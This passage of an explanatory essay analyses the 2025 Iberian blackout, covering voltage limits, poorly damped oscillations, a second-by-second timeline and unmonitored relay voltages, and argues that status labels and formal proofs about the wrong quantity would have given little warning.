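Iberdrola and Endesa, which run power plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, so a reader may suspect a slant against the grid operator. Different boundaries could also explain the disagreement. On the 400-kilovolt (kV) network, the upper limit was 435 kV in Spain and 420 kV in Portugal. A voltage of 425 kV would have exceeded the limit in Portugal, and so been an emergency under Article 18, but not in Spain.

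The Spanish voltage limit was also close to the level at which generators could disconnect. They were allowed to do so at 435 or 440 kV, according to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. EPRI found that the voltage changed by about 45 kV in five minutes at one point that morning. At that rate, a voltage rising past the 435 kV limit would reach 440 kV in about 33 seconds.

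#### What happened inside the permitted range

The voltage varied more from about 09:00, with larger swings after 10:30, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025). From 12:03 the grid oscillated 0.63 times a second, and from 12:19 to 12:22 it was part of a slower oscillation across continental Europe, at 0.21 times a second.

The damping ratio measures how quickly such a swing dies away. EPRI says good practice is to keep the ratio above 5 per cent, and it estimated 1 per cent or less in four periods between 11:02 and 12:19. The slower oscillation would halve in size in about 10 seconds at 5 per cent and about 53 seconds at 1 per cent. The estimate is less informative about the faster oscillation, which the panel traced to a converter, because a swing looks undamped while something keeps driving it.

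None of this counted as an incident on ENTSO-E's Incident Classification Scale, which grades disturbances after the event and is separate from the Article 18 states. According to a section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the oscillations met none of the scale's criteria. Neither did Spain's high voltage, which was more than 10 per cent above its reference value for 16 seconds, because the scale requires more than 30. Such a threshold keeps brief, harmless spikes out of the statistics, but in this case the grid collapsed before 30 seconds had passed.

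Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines within Spain. The voltage then rose, because lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they absorb. ENTSO-E says the voltage was still within the operational range. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, quotes an earlier ENTSO-E statement that the voltage was between 390 and 420 kV after the second oscillation, before the rise. Operators who looked only at the oscillation would have seen an improvement.

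#### How long the labels gave

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reconstructs the last minutes before the blackout from the panel's reports. The times below come from that paper and ENTSO-E's briefing. Red Eléctrica puts the blackout at 12:33:24.

| Time | What happened | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants start to cut their output, by about 500 megawatts (MW) in 48 seconds | 84 |
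| 12:32:57 | Plants supplying 355 MW disconnect near Granada | 27 |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz | 8 |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces | 7 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 5 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | 3 |

"90 Seconds from Normal to Blackout" (Power Magazine, 2026) is about right if the time is counted from the cuts in output. A label based on the voltage limits would have given much less warning. When the Granada plants disconnected and the collapse began, the 400 kV network there was at 417.9 kV, below both the Spanish and the Portuguese upper limits. The label could therefore still have read "within limits" when operators had 27 seconds left.

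The omitted variable was the voltage at the relays, the devices that disconnect a plant to protect it. Albustami and Taha point out that a relay often measures the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, and this voltage can be too high while the transmission voltage is acceptable. Control rooms generally monitor the transmission side.

Healthy readings of other quantities did not prevent the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025) says the system's inertia was above the recommended level. Inertia comes from the energy stored in heavy rotating machines, and it slows changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept the two countries synchronised with the European grid.

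The plants also affected each other, which a diagram of one plant would leave out. Those near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavolt-amperes of reactive power (MVAr) as well as supplying electricity. When they disconnected, that absorption stopped, and the voltage rose at other plants and tripped their relays. The earlier cuts in output had a similar effect, because many Spanish renewable plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha estimate that a cut of 500 MW removed about 100 MVAr of absorption.

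The automatic defence plans then responded to the falling frequency, rather than the high voltage, by cutting off customers. That is the right response to a shortage of generation, but losing load can push the voltage up further. ENTSO-E says the plans could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

Manual control was too slow as well. Operators in Spain had to switch shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand, and about 42 per cent of the reactors' capacity was unconnected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected reactors earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. EPRI counted 17 reactors disconnected, 5 lines connected and 2 voltage settings changed within one ten-minute period. Security analysis tools often run every five or ten minutes, so the grid could have changed a dozen times or more between two results. EPRI adds that the public reports don't document which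 tools the Spanish control room had.

A warning had come six days earlier, on the evening of 22 April. EPRI reports that the voltage in south-west Spain rose by about 20 kV in under two minutes and passed 435 kV, and that protection systems disconnected some grid users. Nobody has published a full report on that event. An assessor who asked for an explanation of every unexpected crossing would have had reason to stop at this one.

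#### Rules and proofs about the wrong quantity

Spain's rules for conventional power stations had a gap similar to the one in a reward for time spent in Normal. ENTSO-E says these stations had to keep their reactive power close to a reference value for at least 75 per cent of the time. The rule did not specify how fast they should respond to a change in voltage, so a station could comply and still be of little use during a sudden rise. There was also no penalty for missing the target. Some stations did miss it, though ENTSO-E says they may have had exemptions. These facts do not show that anyone exploited the rule.

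A proof can have the same weakness. In June 2025, before the panel had reported, Dalrymple cited the blackout as the kind of incident AI could help mitigate. He gave as one example of a requirement to prove that voltage must never drop below a given level. A controller that met this requirement could still have allowed the blackout, because voltage rose. Voltage on the 400 kV network was still below 435 kV when the Granada plants disconnected, so a proof that it stays below that level would not have ruled out the disconnection either. Dalrymple wants operators to keep monitoring whether conditions match the model's assumptions, but this would have helped only if those assumptions included relay voltages.

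Albustami and Taha propose a better boundary. For each possible next event, such as a plant trip or a switched reactor, their software calculates the voltage at every relay in the short time before the relay would act. It reports which plants would disconnect and whether any fast control could prevent it. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Spanish mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a further trip in that time. A control room could show the result as a single label, "next trip may spread", while every voltage is still within limits.

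The method was designed after the blackout, though, when the mechanism was known, and was tested on model grids. It also needs the relay settings, and ENTSO-E found that many protection settings in Spain departed from the requirements or did not suit the system. Where settings are missing, the software assumes a range and reports that it cannot confirm that the plant is safe. A grid with many unknown relays would therefore show this warning much of the time, until someone recorded the settings on site.
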